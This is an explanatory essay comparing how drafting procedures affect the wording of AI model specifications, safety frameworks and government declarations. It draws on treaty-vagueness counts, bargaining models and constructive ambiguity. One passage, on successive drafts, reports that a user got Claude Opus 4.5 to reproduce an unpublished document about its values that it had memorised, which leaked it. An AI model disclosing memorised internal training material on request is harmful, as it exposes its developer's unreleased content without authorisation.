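# How drafting procedures shape model specifications, AI safety frameworks and AI declarations

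## What are AI value documents, and who takes part in writing them?

An AI value document is a published text in which a company or a group of governments sets out how AI systems or their makers should behave. The issuer treats it as binding or as guidance. The three main kinds are model specifications, in which companies describe how they want their models to behave; safety frameworks, in which companies commit themselves to tests and safeguards; and declarations, which governments negotiate with one another.

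The people who write these texts work in very different ways. Two lead authors may take charge of the wording and sign it, dozens of employees may contribute passages, or diplomats may go through a draft line by line, knowing that any one of them can block it. Researchers who study courts, treaties, expert panels and climate assessments have long asked whether such differences affect the wording that results. Most of the measurements come from their work, and there is much less evidence about AI documents.

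### Three kinds of document

A model specification is a company's description of the values and behaviour it intends for its AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published one, called the Model Spec, since 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company trains its models to follow the text and evaluates them against it. Some of the Spec sets hard rules, mostly prohibitions, that no user or outside developer can override, but a larger part sets defaults, such as tone, that they can change.

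Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls its specification a constitution. The name comes from a training method, Constitutional AI, which *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes as having two stages. In the first, the model revises its own answers using excerpts from the constitution, and the developers train it on the revisions. The second is reinforcement learning, or training by reward, in which an AI system grades answers by applying the constitution, whereas earlier methods relied on the preferences of human raters. Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026, and *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it in a similar way, to make training data and to rank the model's responses. A clumsy sentence in a model specification can therefore affect both the data a model is trained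 on and how its responses are graded.

A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers the risks of the company's most capable models and the safeguards it requires as those risks rise. A safety framework gives duties to the company's staff, whereas a model specification is mostly about the model. But OpenAI's Model Spec also contains promises about the company's own conduct, such as never deliberately using system messages (standing instructions that it gives the model) to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT.

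A declaration is a text on AI that governments agree on and can use to coordinate, though it creates no legal duty. An early one is the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at a summit in England in November 2023. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) describes how UN diplomats treat wording that once passed by consensus as "agreed language", which they can reuse in later texts without renegotiating it. Its cases come from arms control, but the same habit would explain why delegations fight over sentences about AI that have no legal force.

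### Who writes, who comments and who approves

A drafting procedure is the set of rules and habits that settle who writes a text, who comments on it, who can block it and whose name it bears. It has four features that a researcher can record, and sometimes vary:

- Group size is the number of people who take part in the drafting.
- The decision rule is the condition a text has to meet before the group adopts it.
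- A review round is one cycle in which the writers circulate a draft, others comment, and the writers revise.
- Attribution is the public linking of a text, or a part of it, to a named person.

The number of people who take part in writing a value document depends on what counts as taking part. OpenAI's account of the Model Spec describes at least three groups of different sizes: anyone at the company can comment, dozens of people have contributed text, and a cross-section of departments approves the final changes. A finding about large groups of writers may not apply to large groups of commenters.

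The gap is widest where one person or small team, called the pen-holder, writes the text and everyone else comments. The term comes from the UN Security Council, where the pen-holder is a country. France, the United Kingdom and the United States are pen-holders, alone or jointly, on most subjects, according to Security Council Report's *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026). A typical pen-holder consults the other permanent members, sends a draft to all fifteen members, goes through it with them line by line, revises it, and then sets a deadline after which silence counts as acceptance. Renewing a peace operation's mandate this way takes roughly two to three weeks.

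The pen-holder also has a large say over the timetable. A short one gives other countries less opportunity to raise awkward points and leaves their experts little chance to contribute. Two texts produced by the same fifteen members under the same voting rule can therefore differ because they had different pen-holders.

Claude's constitution seems to have had pen-holders too. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, list two lead authors, three more named people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and thank colleagues and external reviewers. People named as authors can remain associated with the document when they speak elsewhere. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, discusses the work at Yale Law School, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic.

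Outsiders have a smaller part. OpenAI collects public feedback on the Model Spec, but people inside the company approve the changes. As Frazier (2026) points out in *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*, Claude's constitution is the unilateral work of its designers, and the users and others whom the model affects gave it no mandate. Beltoft and colleagues borrow the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein's distinction between consulting people, with no obligation to act on their views, and giving them authority over the result. By this distinction, both companies consult outsiders but don't give them authority over the documents.

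Some evidence suggests that wider participation changes the content of these documents. In 2023 Anthropic ran an experiment in which members of the public supplied the principles for a constitution. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) notes that the result put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility than the company's own constitution. This is only weak evidence about procedure, because the two versions differed in who contributed, how many people contributed and how they worked, and the comparison can't separate the effects of those differences.

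### What one objector can do

Suppose twenty people have almost finished a text and one of them cannot accept a paragraph. What happens next depends on the decision rule.

| Rule | The objector stays silent or abstains | The objector objects openly |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity: every member must vote for the text | The text fails, one vote short | The text fails |
| Consensus: the group adopts without a vote if no member objects strongly enough to block | The text passes | The text normally fails, or goes to a vote if the rules provide for one |
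| Rough consensus: a chair judges whether the group has answered the objections | The text passes, unless the chair sees a problem that nobody has answered | The text passes if the chair finds that the group has answered the objection |
| Majority: more than half must vote for the text | The text passes | The text passes, nineteen to one |

Consensus differs from unanimity. Ebo and Prizeman explain that a government can join a consensus while disliking much of the text, as long as it doesn't object. But by the UN's account, if 192 member states agree on a resolution and one asks for a vote, there is no consensus. Some governments let a text pass but disassociate themselves from parts of it. The United States did this in July 2025 with a UN working group's report on digital security, listing the four passages by paragraph number.

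Diplomats disagree about what counts as blocking a consensus. In March 2013 Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. According to *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?*, Mexico and several other countries argued that the support of an overwhelming majority was enough, Russia called this a manipulation, and the conference president ruled that the treaty had failed. Days later the UN General Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. At the Cancún climate conference of 2010, the president overruled Bolivia's objection and declared a consensus. A lone objector's power therefore depends partly on the chair, even under a rule that seems to leave the chair no discretion.

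Rough consensus makes that discretion official. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, uses it, and *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains why. Full consensus would let one person block a decision by repeating "No", while a plain vote would let the majority ignore a good argument. The chair therefore asks who cannot live with a choice and why, then decides whether the group has properly considered the answer. A hundred people in favour and five against may not amount to rough consensus if the five have found a flaw that nobody has dealt with. Objectors are owed a reasoned explanation and can appeal.

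What an objector needs depends on the decision rule. Under unanimity or consensus, an objector can bargain by threatening to block, whatever the merits of the objection. Under rough consensus the objector needs an argument, and under majority rule the objector needs allies.

Beltoft and colleagues propose that AI constitutions mark some provisions as "contested" and print the minority's wording beside the main one, with equal standing, much as constitutional courts publish dissenting opinions. One person's objection would not qualify, because the disagreement has to be shared by a whole constituency and persist after informed discussion.

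### Hedging, vagueness and ambition

Critics of a weak text often fail to distinguish three complaints: that it doesn't bind its issuer, that its scope is unclear, and that it requires too little. These can vary separately. For example, the promise "We will test every model before release" could be made less binding without making its scope less clear or its requirements less demanding.

- Hedging is wording that lowers the writer's commitment to a claim or promise. "We intend to test every model before release" covers the same models, the same tests and the same deadline, but the company has only reported a plan.
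- Vagueness is wording that leaves open which cases a statement covers. "We will take appropriate steps to check every model before release" is as firm as the original. A reader can no longer tell what would break it.
- Ambition is how far the addressees would have to depart from what they would do anyway. "We will test every model before release and every month after it" is just as firm and about as specific, and it demands more work.

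Unlike the other properties, ambition can't be judged from the text alone. A promise to test models has no ambition if the company already tests every one, however stern the promise sounds. OpenAI is fairly open that it usually aims between zero and three months ahead of what its models do at present. Vague wording also makes ambition hard to judge, since "appropriate steps" could mean a year of testing or an afternoon.

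Unlike the invented examples, real sentences can contain expressions that are both hedges and vague. Askell and colleagues write that higher-priority considerations "should generally dominate lower-priority ones". The word "generally" hedges by softening the instruction, and it is vague because it doesn't specify the exceptions. "Where feasible" also does both. Anyone who counts hedges and vague terms has to decide how to classify such expressions.

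Drafters sometimes leave guidance vague on purpose. OpenAI's writers treat "be honest" as a good value that cannot settle cases by itself, so they try to spell out conflicts between rules. Askell and colleagues mostly prefer to cultivate judgment. They grant that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, and they keep a few for cases where errors would be very serious. But they expect rigid rules to fail in situations nobody foresaw, and they worry that a narrow rule can teach a model something unintended about its own character.

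### Why cause is hard to establish

Suppose a researcher collects a few hundred texts and finds that those adopted by consensus are vaguer than those adopted by majority vote. Decision rules aren't assigned at random, and whatever led a group to choose its rule may also have led it to write vaguely, so this finding alone wouldn't show that the rule caused the vagueness.

Lockwood Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, treats consensus as an explicit choice and argues that states press for it when they expect to be outvoted, whether or not they are great powers. If that's right, consensus rules are found where members' interests diverge, and we would expect guarded wording in those cases under any rule. The choice also depends on the period. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations, found an abrupt and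 widespread rise in consensus, and tests six competing explanations for it.

Subject matter also varies with the decision rule. The General Assembly's disarmament committee recently put 49 of its 63 adopted proposals to a vote and held 160 further votes on single paragraphs, while the legal committee, according to Ebo and Prizeman, follows a tradition of consensus. Differences between the two committees' texts could therefore come from their subjects rather than their decision rules.

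UN Security Council drafts go through more review rounds when members are already at odds, as Security Council Report describes, so a heavily revised text may be cautious because of that disagreement rather than because of the revisions. Some texts are never published. The Council's presidential statements need every member's agreement, and their number has fallen in recent years, possibly because tensions have made agreement harder. The published statements are probably the ones that were easier to agree on, and a study of them would miss the drafts that failed.

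The official rule may not be the one that shaped the text. Members of the World Trade Organization may decide by simple majority but almost never vote. The Arms Trade Treaty would appear in a dataset as adopted by majority, but its negotiators wrote it for a conference where three countries could block it. Lockwood Payton also describes the opposite case, in which states seek consensus while bargaining "in the shadow of the vote" that would follow if they failed.

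AI documents also differ in their intended readers, which makes the effect of drafting procedure harder to isolate. OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people, while Anthropic writes its document mainly for Claude and accepts that the public will find it harder to read in exchange for precision. The two companies also differ in how many people write and whose names appear, so a difference in style between the documents could come from the procedure, the reader, or the authors' views about rules and judgment. Experiments that assign procedures at random would give better evidence, as would cases where a body changed its drafting procedure but kept writing about the same subject.

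Successive drafts would also help, because they show which words were added or removed after which comment, but issuers rarely publish them. An earlier version of Claude's constitution reached outsiders only through a leak. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts that in late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that it had memorized in training. Amanda Askell soon confirmed that Anthropic had used the document to train the model, and the company published the current constitution in January.

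## How can hedging, vagueness and ambition be measured?

Researchers need separate measures for hedging and vagueness, because a commitment can have one without the other. For example, a trade treaty might require that the parties "shall substantially increase exports", which is firm but vague. A government whose exports rise by 5% has arguably kept that promise, because nobody defined "substantially". A promise to endeavour to increase exports by 20% is hedged but precise. The same 5% rise would then make people doubt the government's good faith, although it only promised to try.

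### Counting vague words in treaties

Vagueness has a well-developed measure, partly because scholars who judged it by reading kept disagreeing. Abbott and colleagues described the European Union as highly precise in 2000, while Hooghe and colleagues called it an organisation of "studied imprecision" in 2019. Some of the disagreement came from different definitions of precision. Gastinger and Schmidtke's dictionary-based measure of imprecision (DIMI) counts words from a list instead of relying on a reader's judgment, so anyone can repeat the count and get the same number.

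The two political scientists built their list of vague words starting from two articles, published in 2000, on how law-like international agreements are. They reviewed 473 articles that cited at least one of the two and had themselves been cited at least five times. From these they identified seven words as the core signs of vague language: "appropriate", "reasonable", "critical", "necessary", "essential", "substantial" and "adequate". They then added synonyms from a thesaurus, bringing the list to 54.

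The list of vague words excludes expressions such as "good faith" and "common interest", which are also vague, because its designers wanted only the words that negotiators habitually use to leave more room for interpretation. Most words are fuzzy to some degree, so a list of all of them would flag nearly every sentence.

The count itself takes four steps:

1. Take the body of the treaty, without its preamble, annexes or protocols.
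2. Split it into sentences, treating colons and semicolons as sentence endings too, and drop anything of four words or fewer.
3. Mark each sentence that contains at least one of the 54 words.
4. Divide the number of marked sentences by the total.

A treaty with 18 marked sentences out of 200 would score 0.09, or 9%. A sentence with three listed words counts once, because linguists argue that a single vague word makes the whole sentence vague.

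People worry most about the word "necessary" on the list, because a sentence like "it is absolutely necessary that states comply" leaves very little open. The list's designers answer that treaty drafters almost always use "shall" for an obligation, and often use "necessary" in phrases like "if deemed necessary". That's a reasonable defence for treaties, but it applies less well to documents companies write about AI, because those companies don't follow the same drafting conventions.

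### What the count found in 76 founding treaties

DIMI's designers applied it to the founding treaties of 76 international organisations, which contain almost 20,000 sentences. On average, 9.3% of a treaty's sentences were imprecise. The three most common imprecise words, "necessary", "appropriate" and "reasonable", appeared in more than 1,500 marked sentences, while the next seven words together produced only about 500 hits.

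The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) had the highest score, 23.4%, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had the lowest, zero. The Cold War blocs and Europe's non-aligned countries argued over the OSCE's founding text, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for two and a half years, in thousands of official sessions. ASEAN's five founders agreed on a short declaration after a few meetings, with little controversy.

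ASEAN's score of zero also shows a limit of the method. The organisation is known for informal cooperation, with few structured procedures and a weak secretariat, which many people would call vague. DIMI covers only the words used, so a text that omits a subject gets the same score as one that settles it exactly.

The designers then used ordinary least-squares regression to estimate how the share of imprecise sentences varies with each of four features of an organisation, holding the others constant.

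| Feature | How they measured it | Association with imprecision |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal power | Whether exactly one major power was among the founders | 15 percentage points higher |
| Delegation | Index from 0 to 1 of the authority members hand to the organisation's agents | 20 percentage points higher at the top of the index than at the bottom |
| Number of states | Count of founding members | Not statistically significant |
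| Pooling | Index from 0 to 1 of how far members give up vetoes and accept binding decisions | Not statistically significant |

The designers had expected the results for power and delegation. A powerful state may join more readily if the rules are loose enough for it to interpret in its own favour without openly breaking them. Members who delegate work to a secretariat may want its mandate to be loose enough to cover unforeseen events.

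The estimated effects are surprisingly large. Fifteen points is more than the average treaty's score, and adding it to that average gives a higher score than the OSCE's. The directions of the two effects seem more reliable than their sizes. They held with controls for democracy, legal tradition and the range of policy areas, and without three outliers, including the OSCE. They also held when the designers used only the seven core words or dropped each of those words in turn.

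The results were less robust in other checks. The result for delegation fell just short of significance (p = 0.107) when the designers measured imprecision by the share of words instead of the share of sentences, although the two measures correlate at 0.93. The result for power held when they counted major powers but disappeared when they used a finer index of how concentrated material power was among the members.

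The null result on the number of states matters most for the question of group size, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. In a test of that feature alone, treaties with more founders were significantly vaguer, but the association lost its significance after controlling for power, delegation and pooling. The sample is also small, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. And the number of founding states is a rough proxy for the size of a drafting group, since a hundred states can leave the wording to a handful of diplomats.

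We also can't infer from the result on pooling whether consensus makes a text vaguer. The pooling index includes voting rules, but these govern the organisation's decisions once it exists, and its founders may have negotiated the treaty under a different rule. The designers make no causal claims for any of the four results.

### Trying the count on three AI texts

This smaller version of the same exercise uses only the seven core words and the first 20 sentences of three AI value documents: the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution. It illustrates the method, but the sample is far too small to rank the documents.

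Choosing where to start the count takes some judgment. OpenAI (2025) describes the overview of its October 27, 2025 Model Spec, since revised, as mainly for human readers and the rest as direct instructions to the model. The count therefore skips the overview, much as DIMI skips preambles, and begins at "Above all else". For Claude's constitution, it skips the preface and begins at "Claude is trained by Anthropic". The count also excludes headings and lists of labels.

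| Text | Sentences with a core word | The same count, splitting at colons and semicolons | Words found in the ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | "appropriate" (in two sentences), "substantial" |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | none |
| Claude's constitution | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 | "necessary", "critical" |

Each of the 20 sentences counts for five percentage points, so small choices about how to count can change the results a lot. DIMI's rule about colons and semicolons splits some sentences in two, which pushes the last few out of the first 20 and removes one hit each from the declaration and the constitution. Accepting variants of the core words would raise the declaration's count from three to four, because it calls certain issues "critically important" and affirms the "necessity" of addressing them.

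Chance could also account for the gap between the declaration and the Model Spec. If three marked sentences fell at random among forty, twenty from each document, all three would be in the same document about 23% of the time. The passages also differ in content, since the Model Spec's sentences explain how to rank instructions, while the constitution's describe Anthropic's mission and its general approach.

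Some of DIMI's hits are wrong. It gives the same weight to two sentences in the Bletchley Declaration, although only one gives governments extra room to interpret a duty. The first warns that "substantial risks may arise" from misuse, which describes a danger and imposes no duty. The second, a few sentences later, suggests that countries classify risks "where appropriate", which lets each government decide whether to do so.

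The list of core words also misses some hedged sentences entirely. The Model Spec scores zero, although it contains the sentence "Inapplicable instructions should typically be ignored", in which "typically" allows for exceptions without naming any. Askell and colleagues write in the constitution that they "generally favor" cultivating judgment over strict rules, and that statement contains no core word either. A drafter who knew the list could hedge and still score zero by using "typically" and "generally" instead of diplomatic phrases such as "as appropriate".

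DIMI is most useful as its designers intended, on large collections of texts whose authors bargained over individual words. Some of its mistakes should average out across several hundred treaties, but they may not when comparing two company documents by different authors, because one author's habits can run through a whole text.

### Counting hedges and scoring readability

Hedging can be measured in a similar way, by counting the words in a text that appear on a list such as "may", "might" and "could", then dividing by the length of the text. This is easy to do and repeat, but the same word can serve different purposes. When OpenAI writes that it "may insert system messages", it is reserving a power for itself, whereas the "may" in the Bletchley sentence about risks softens a prediction. A list can also omit words that matter. Under the Model Spec, the assistant "must strive to follow" all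 applicable instructions. A count that treated "must" as a sign of firmness but left out "strive" would score that sentence as firm, even though "strive" weakens the requirement.

A document can have a high hedge count because it states uncertainty accurately. Askell and colleagues write that AI "might be" one of the most dangerous technologies in history. Removing "might" would lower the count, but Anthropic would then be claiming more than it knows. Researchers need to distinguish hedged claims about the world from hedged promises before they treat hedging as weakness.

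Readability scores measure something else again. The Flesch Reading Ease formula uses only the length of sentences and words:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text. "We will test every model before release" has seven words and eleven syllables, counting "every" as two, and scores about 67. "We will do our best to keep you safe" has nine one-syllable words and scores about 113, although it promises almost nothing. Readability scores can show whether a long drafting process produced long sentences, but they are a poor measure of vagueness.

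### Asking readers and comparing drafts

A language model can take account of context that a word list ignores, and researchers have used one to score summaries of climate reports. In principle, it could tell "substantial risks" from "where appropriate". But the scores may change with the model or its instructions, so researchers need to check a sample against human judgments. Claude would be a questionable judge of how clear its own constitution is, because several Claude models contributed to the document and Anthropic trains Claude on it.

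Another approach is to skip the wording and look at what happens when people use it. Researchers give several readers the same rule and the same cases, and record how often they disagree about what the rule requires. Raw agreement can flatter a rule, because two people guessing at random will sometimes match. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

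Suppose two readers judge 100 requests, each allows half of them, and they agree on 80. They would agree on about 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Researchers can also use AI models as the readers.

Checking how often readers disagree when they apply a rule to the same requests comes closest to measuring vagueness itself. It takes more work than counting words, and the result depends heavily on which requests are chosen. Nearly everyone will agree about easy requests even if the rule is vague, while a set of borderline requests can make a carefully written rule seem very vague. Readers may also disagree because one of them was careless, or because they dislike what the rule plainly requires.

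Comparing successive drafts avoids some of these difficulties, since the subject and the issuer stay the same. This is possible for at least the published versions of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, presented a version organised around five core values. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared this version with the old text in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found many small rewordings, mostly improvements, and an unchanged set of "red line" principles.

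In one of the changes, OpenAI moved its section on controlling side effects, such as irreversible actions, from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. That makes the rule less binding even if its wording stays the same, so a word count would miss the change. It is unclear how much this matters. Mowshowitz regretted the change but reported an AI model's assessment that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

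Comparing drafts requires the full texts, because issuers' own summaries leave out too much. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe four updates to its Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. They explain the main additions, then mention "minor edits and clarifications" or "copy edits", which could include a hedge such as an added "generally". The September 2025 notes also credit public input for several improvements, but don't identify which comment led to which change.

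### Measuring ambition against what signatories already did

To measure ambition, a researcher needs both the text and a record of what the signatories did before signing it. Suppose two companies each release ten models a year and sign the same promise to test every model before release. If one already tests all ten and the other tests only four, the first can keep the promise without testing any more models, while the second must test six more a year. A word count would give the promise the same score in both cases.

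Past practice only approximates what would have happened without the promise. If customers were already pressing the second company, it might have reached seven tests within the year anyway, in which case the promise accounts for at most three of the extra tests. A researcher can improve the estimate by looking at the trend before the signing or at similar companies that didn't sign. Neither method is perfect, because the companies that sign may be the ones that were already planning to improve.

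This also makes a good compliance record hard to interpret. If every signatory keeps a promise, the promise may have changed their behaviour or just described what they were already doing.

Researchers could measure a model specification's ambition against how the company's models behaved before it adopted the text. They could give an older model requests that a rule covers and record how often it follows the rule. A rule that the model already follows 95% of the time requires little change and is less ambitious than one it follows 60% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges in the October 2025 Spec that its production models don't yet fully reflect the document, which suggests that at least some of it goes beyond current behaviour. But a model can also fall short of an undemanding rule because the training worked badly.

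The choice of older model also matters. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on an earlier version of the constitution before publishing the current one. A comparison with that model would make the published text look less ambitious than it was, because the model had already learned part of what the text prescribes.

For a vague promise, such as a promise to do "appropriate" testing, an honest estimate would give one figure for a lenient reading and another for a strict one.

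## Why might a group write a vaguer text than one person?

A person writing alone can write exactly what they want, but a group needs wording that enough of its members will accept. Drafters have two easy ways to win over a reluctant member. They can demand less, which makes the text less ambitious, or they can make their demands less clear, which makes the text vaguer. A simple bargaining model explains the loss of ambition, but it needs an extra assumption to explain the vagueness.

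### A bargaining model

Suppose five governments are negotiating a single promise about testing AI models, where x is the strength of the promise and is 0 unless they reach an agreement. Each government has an ideal strength, i, and likes a text less the further x is from i in either direction. One government proposes a text, and the others accept or reject it.

A member whose ideal is 2 will accept 4, but only just, because 4 is as far above the ideal as 0 is below it. In general, a member accepts a text that is no further from the ideal than 0 is:

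|x − i| ≤ i, which means 0 ≤ x ≤ 2i

Models of this kind are standard in political science. *Breadth in Judicial Opinions* (Salam 2020) applies one to courts, where the judge who drafts an opinion needs a majority to like it at least as much as the existing law.

Let the five ideals be 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9.

| Member's ideal | Strongest text the member accepts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 12 |
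| 7 | 14 |
| 9 | 18 |

Under unanimity, no text stronger than 4 can pass. Under majority rule, three votes are enough, so the member at 9 can propose 9 and win with the support of the members at 6 and 7.

These figures are upper limits, and the result also depends on who proposes the text. If the member at 2 drafts it, they can propose 2 and get it under either rule, because everyone prefers 2 to nothing. That member would also write 2 alone, so a group can produce a stronger text than its least ambitious member would.

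### What happens when the group grows

Now a sixth member joins with an ideal of 1. The newcomer accepts nothing above 2, so the unanimity cap falls from 4 to 2. The effect is smaller under majority rule, which now requires four votes out of six. The member at 9 can no longer get 9, which only three members would support, but can still get 8, because that is the most the member at 4 will accept.

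If the sixth member's ideal is 7 instead, the member at 2 still holds the unanimity cap at 4, and the member at 9 still gets 9. In this model, the number of members has no effect of its own. Larger groups tend to write weaker texts under unanimity only because they are more likely to include someone whose ideal is very low.

How fast the cap falls depends on how the members' views are spread. Suppose the ideals of n members are independent random draws, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that all of them are above some value t is (1 − t)ⁿ. Adding up that chance over every t from 0 to 1 gives the expected lowest ideal, 1/(n + 1), and the cap is twice the lowest ideal:

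expected unanimity cap = 2/(n + 1)

That comes to 0.5 for three members, 0.2 for nine and about 0.02 for a hundred. A lone author from the same population would write 1 on average. Under majority rule the expected cap stays at 1 for any odd number of members, because it depends on the middle member.

Companies choose their staff and summit hosts choose their guests, so the members of a real group may be much more alike than the random draws the formula assumes. If so, the cap would fall more slowly.

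### The law of the least ambitious program

The political scientist Arild Underdal reached a similar conclusion about treaties in 1980 and called it the "law of the least ambitious program". If all the significant parties have to agree and they consider a measure "only on its own merits", joint action goes no further than the least enthusiastic party will accept. Underdal later limited this power to hold back an agreement to parties that the agreement can't do without. The United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, and the treaty entered into force anyway.

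The condition about merits is important because negotiators often trade. Suppose two members are negotiating a clause on testing and a clause on disclosure. One has ideals of 2 on testing and 8 on disclosure, and the other has the reverse. If they vote on each clause separately under unanimity, neither clause can go above 4. But both would accept a package with 8 on each, which would leave each member a total of 6 points from their ideals, compared with 10 without a deal. Trading produces a stronger text here, and usually a longer one, since each member wants a clause in return.

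Members can also compensate each other in ways that never appear in the text. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) describes how European governments negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants in the 1980s. The United Kingdom was the least ambitious member and had a veto. The other governments isolated it by compensating its allies, and it eventually made concessions.

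Hovi and Sprinz also point out that a unanimity rule protects whatever is already in force, even if it is strong. Suppose the five governments in the model already have a promise of strength 5. The member at 4 will block anything stronger and the member at 6 will block anything weaker, so the promise stays at 5. Something like this happened in the European Union in 1996 and 1997, when the United Kingdom led an attempt to curb the powers of the European Court of Justice. The attempt failed because treaty changes needed every member's consent. Consensus may therefore make a group's first text weak, but it may also make a strong text hard to weaken later.

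Even the order of voting can matter under a unanimity rule. Suppose two members have ideals of 2 and 3, and each proposes their own ideal. Whichever proposal they vote on last will pass. If they vote on 3 first, the member at 2 vetoes it, knowing that the other will then accept 2 rather than nothing. If they vote on 2 first, the member at 3 vetoes it for the same reason.

### Adding vagueness to the model

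Nothing described so far would make a text vague. A promise to publish one test result a year is weak, but everyone knows what it means. Vagueness helps only if the members can read the same clause differently.

Suppose a member with an ideal of 2 reads "appropriate testing" as a promise of strength 2, and a member with an ideal of 6 reads it as a promise of strength 6. Both think they got exactly what they wanted, which no clear clause could achieve. A clear promise of strength 4 would be two points from each member's ideal, leaving the member at 2 no better off than with no promise. If the member at 6 would refuse to sign anything below 5, no clear clause can pass, but the vague one still can.

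This works only if at least one member is too optimistic. A court, a regulator or the people carrying out the promise will eventually have to decide what "appropriate" means. If both members think the two readings are equally likely to prevail, each expects to end up two points from their ideal on average, just as with a clear 4, so vagueness gains them nothing. If each thinks their own reading has an 80% chance of prevailing, which can't be true for both, each expects to end up only 0.8 points away and both prefer the vague clause.

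Law & Liberty's *Originalism and the Incentives of the Legislator* describes the same behaviour in legislatures as a lottery. When several coalitions disagree about a provision and none has a majority, they write it ambiguously and leave the courts or the bureaucracy to pick a winner. Each coalition votes for the bill if it expects a net gain.

Vagueness can also help negotiators who aren't optimistic, because it saves time and lets them say at home that they conceded nothing.

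Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity, a term usually credited to Henry Kissinger. The best-known example is UN Security Council Resolution 242, adopted after the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The English text calls for Israel to withdraw from "territories occupied", without "the" before "territories", so it can mean all of them or only some. The French text includes the article. Arab governments have relied on the French version to argue for full withdrawal, and Israel has rejected that reading. The ambiguity helped a divided Council agree on a text, but the parties went on disagreeing about what it required.

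Climate negotiators also use deliberate imprecision, which lets each side keep its position. Biniaz (2016), in *Comma but Differentiated Responsibilities*, lists it among more than thirty ways they have settled disputes over wording, drawing on a long career as a lawyer for the US State Department. For example, the 1992 climate convention sets out, in very convoluted paragraphs, the aim that richer countries should return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. In the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CleanLaw EP112 Transcript* (2026), Biniaz says the paragraphs would probably have become "unacceptable to someone in the world if they were really, really clear". This is a guess about what would have happened, but Biniaz took part in the negotiations.

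### Agreeing on the words but not on the reasons

A group can also agree on what to do while disagreeing about why, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes judges who agree on the result of a case, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without settling any deeper principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific.

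In the 1992 climate convention, governments agreed that developed countries should take the lead. But they disagreed about whether this was because those countries had caused more of the problem or because they could afford to do more, according to *Global Climate Change Governance*, from the sustainable development think tank IISD.

A group that can't agree on a principle may still agree on a specific rule and write that instead, which should make its text more precise. For example, two people might disagree about whether AI models should ever refuse a lawful request on moral grounds but agree that a model must not help anyone build a biological weapon.

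Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, adds a second kind of agreement, common in constitution-writing, where people agree on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech", without agreeing on what follows from them. So disagreement can push drafters towards either specific cases or broad phrases, and the theory doesn't predict which they will choose. The choice may depend on their job, since judges have to decide the case in front of them, whereas people negotiating a declaration can leave the cases for later. Klabbers (2025), in *Disagreement Reduced to Writing*, notes that Sunstein's original article was about judges and not lawmakers, and adopts the international lawyer Philip Allott's idea that treaties mostly record disagreement.

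### Incomplete contracts

Economists have a more mundane explanation for gaps and vague terms. A contract is incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties must do in every possible situation. Tirole (1999) remarks that almost every economist would agree that real contracts look quite incomplete, and that many are vague about important things or leave them out. Nobody can foresee everything, and writing terms for unlikely events takes time. A lone author has the same difficulties, but they are greater for a group, because its members have to agree on the terms for each extra situation.

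Oliver Hart, who shared the Nobel prize in economics for work on contracts, started by asking why one firm would buy another when it could sign a contract with it. Part of the answer is that an owner gets to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A company that writes its own model specification keeps this power, so gaps may do it little harm. But a government that signs a declaration has to worry about how other governments will fill the gaps.

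### Why a lone author might be vague too

Some reasons for vagueness have nothing to do with groups. In *The Value of Vagueness*, Staton and Vanberg (2008) begin by asking why a judge would write a vague ruling when governments are less likely to carry out vague rulings than clear ones. In their model, the court is a single author that orders a government to change a policy the government would rather keep.

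A court has two reasons to write a vague order. Officials may know better than judges how to achieve the result, so a court that is unsure of the best policy can gain by leaving them discretion. Open defiance also damages the court, and it is harder to prove that a government has defied a vague order. But a clear order puts more pressure on the government to comply, because the public can see whether it has obeyed.

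According to the model in *Rational Remedies* (Staton and Romero, 2019), a court usually writes more clearly the more the government disagrees with it, in order to increase the pressure. Expected defiance makes the court vaguer only if it is extremely worried about people seeing the defiance. Uncertainty about the best policy has the simpler effect of making its orders vaguer.

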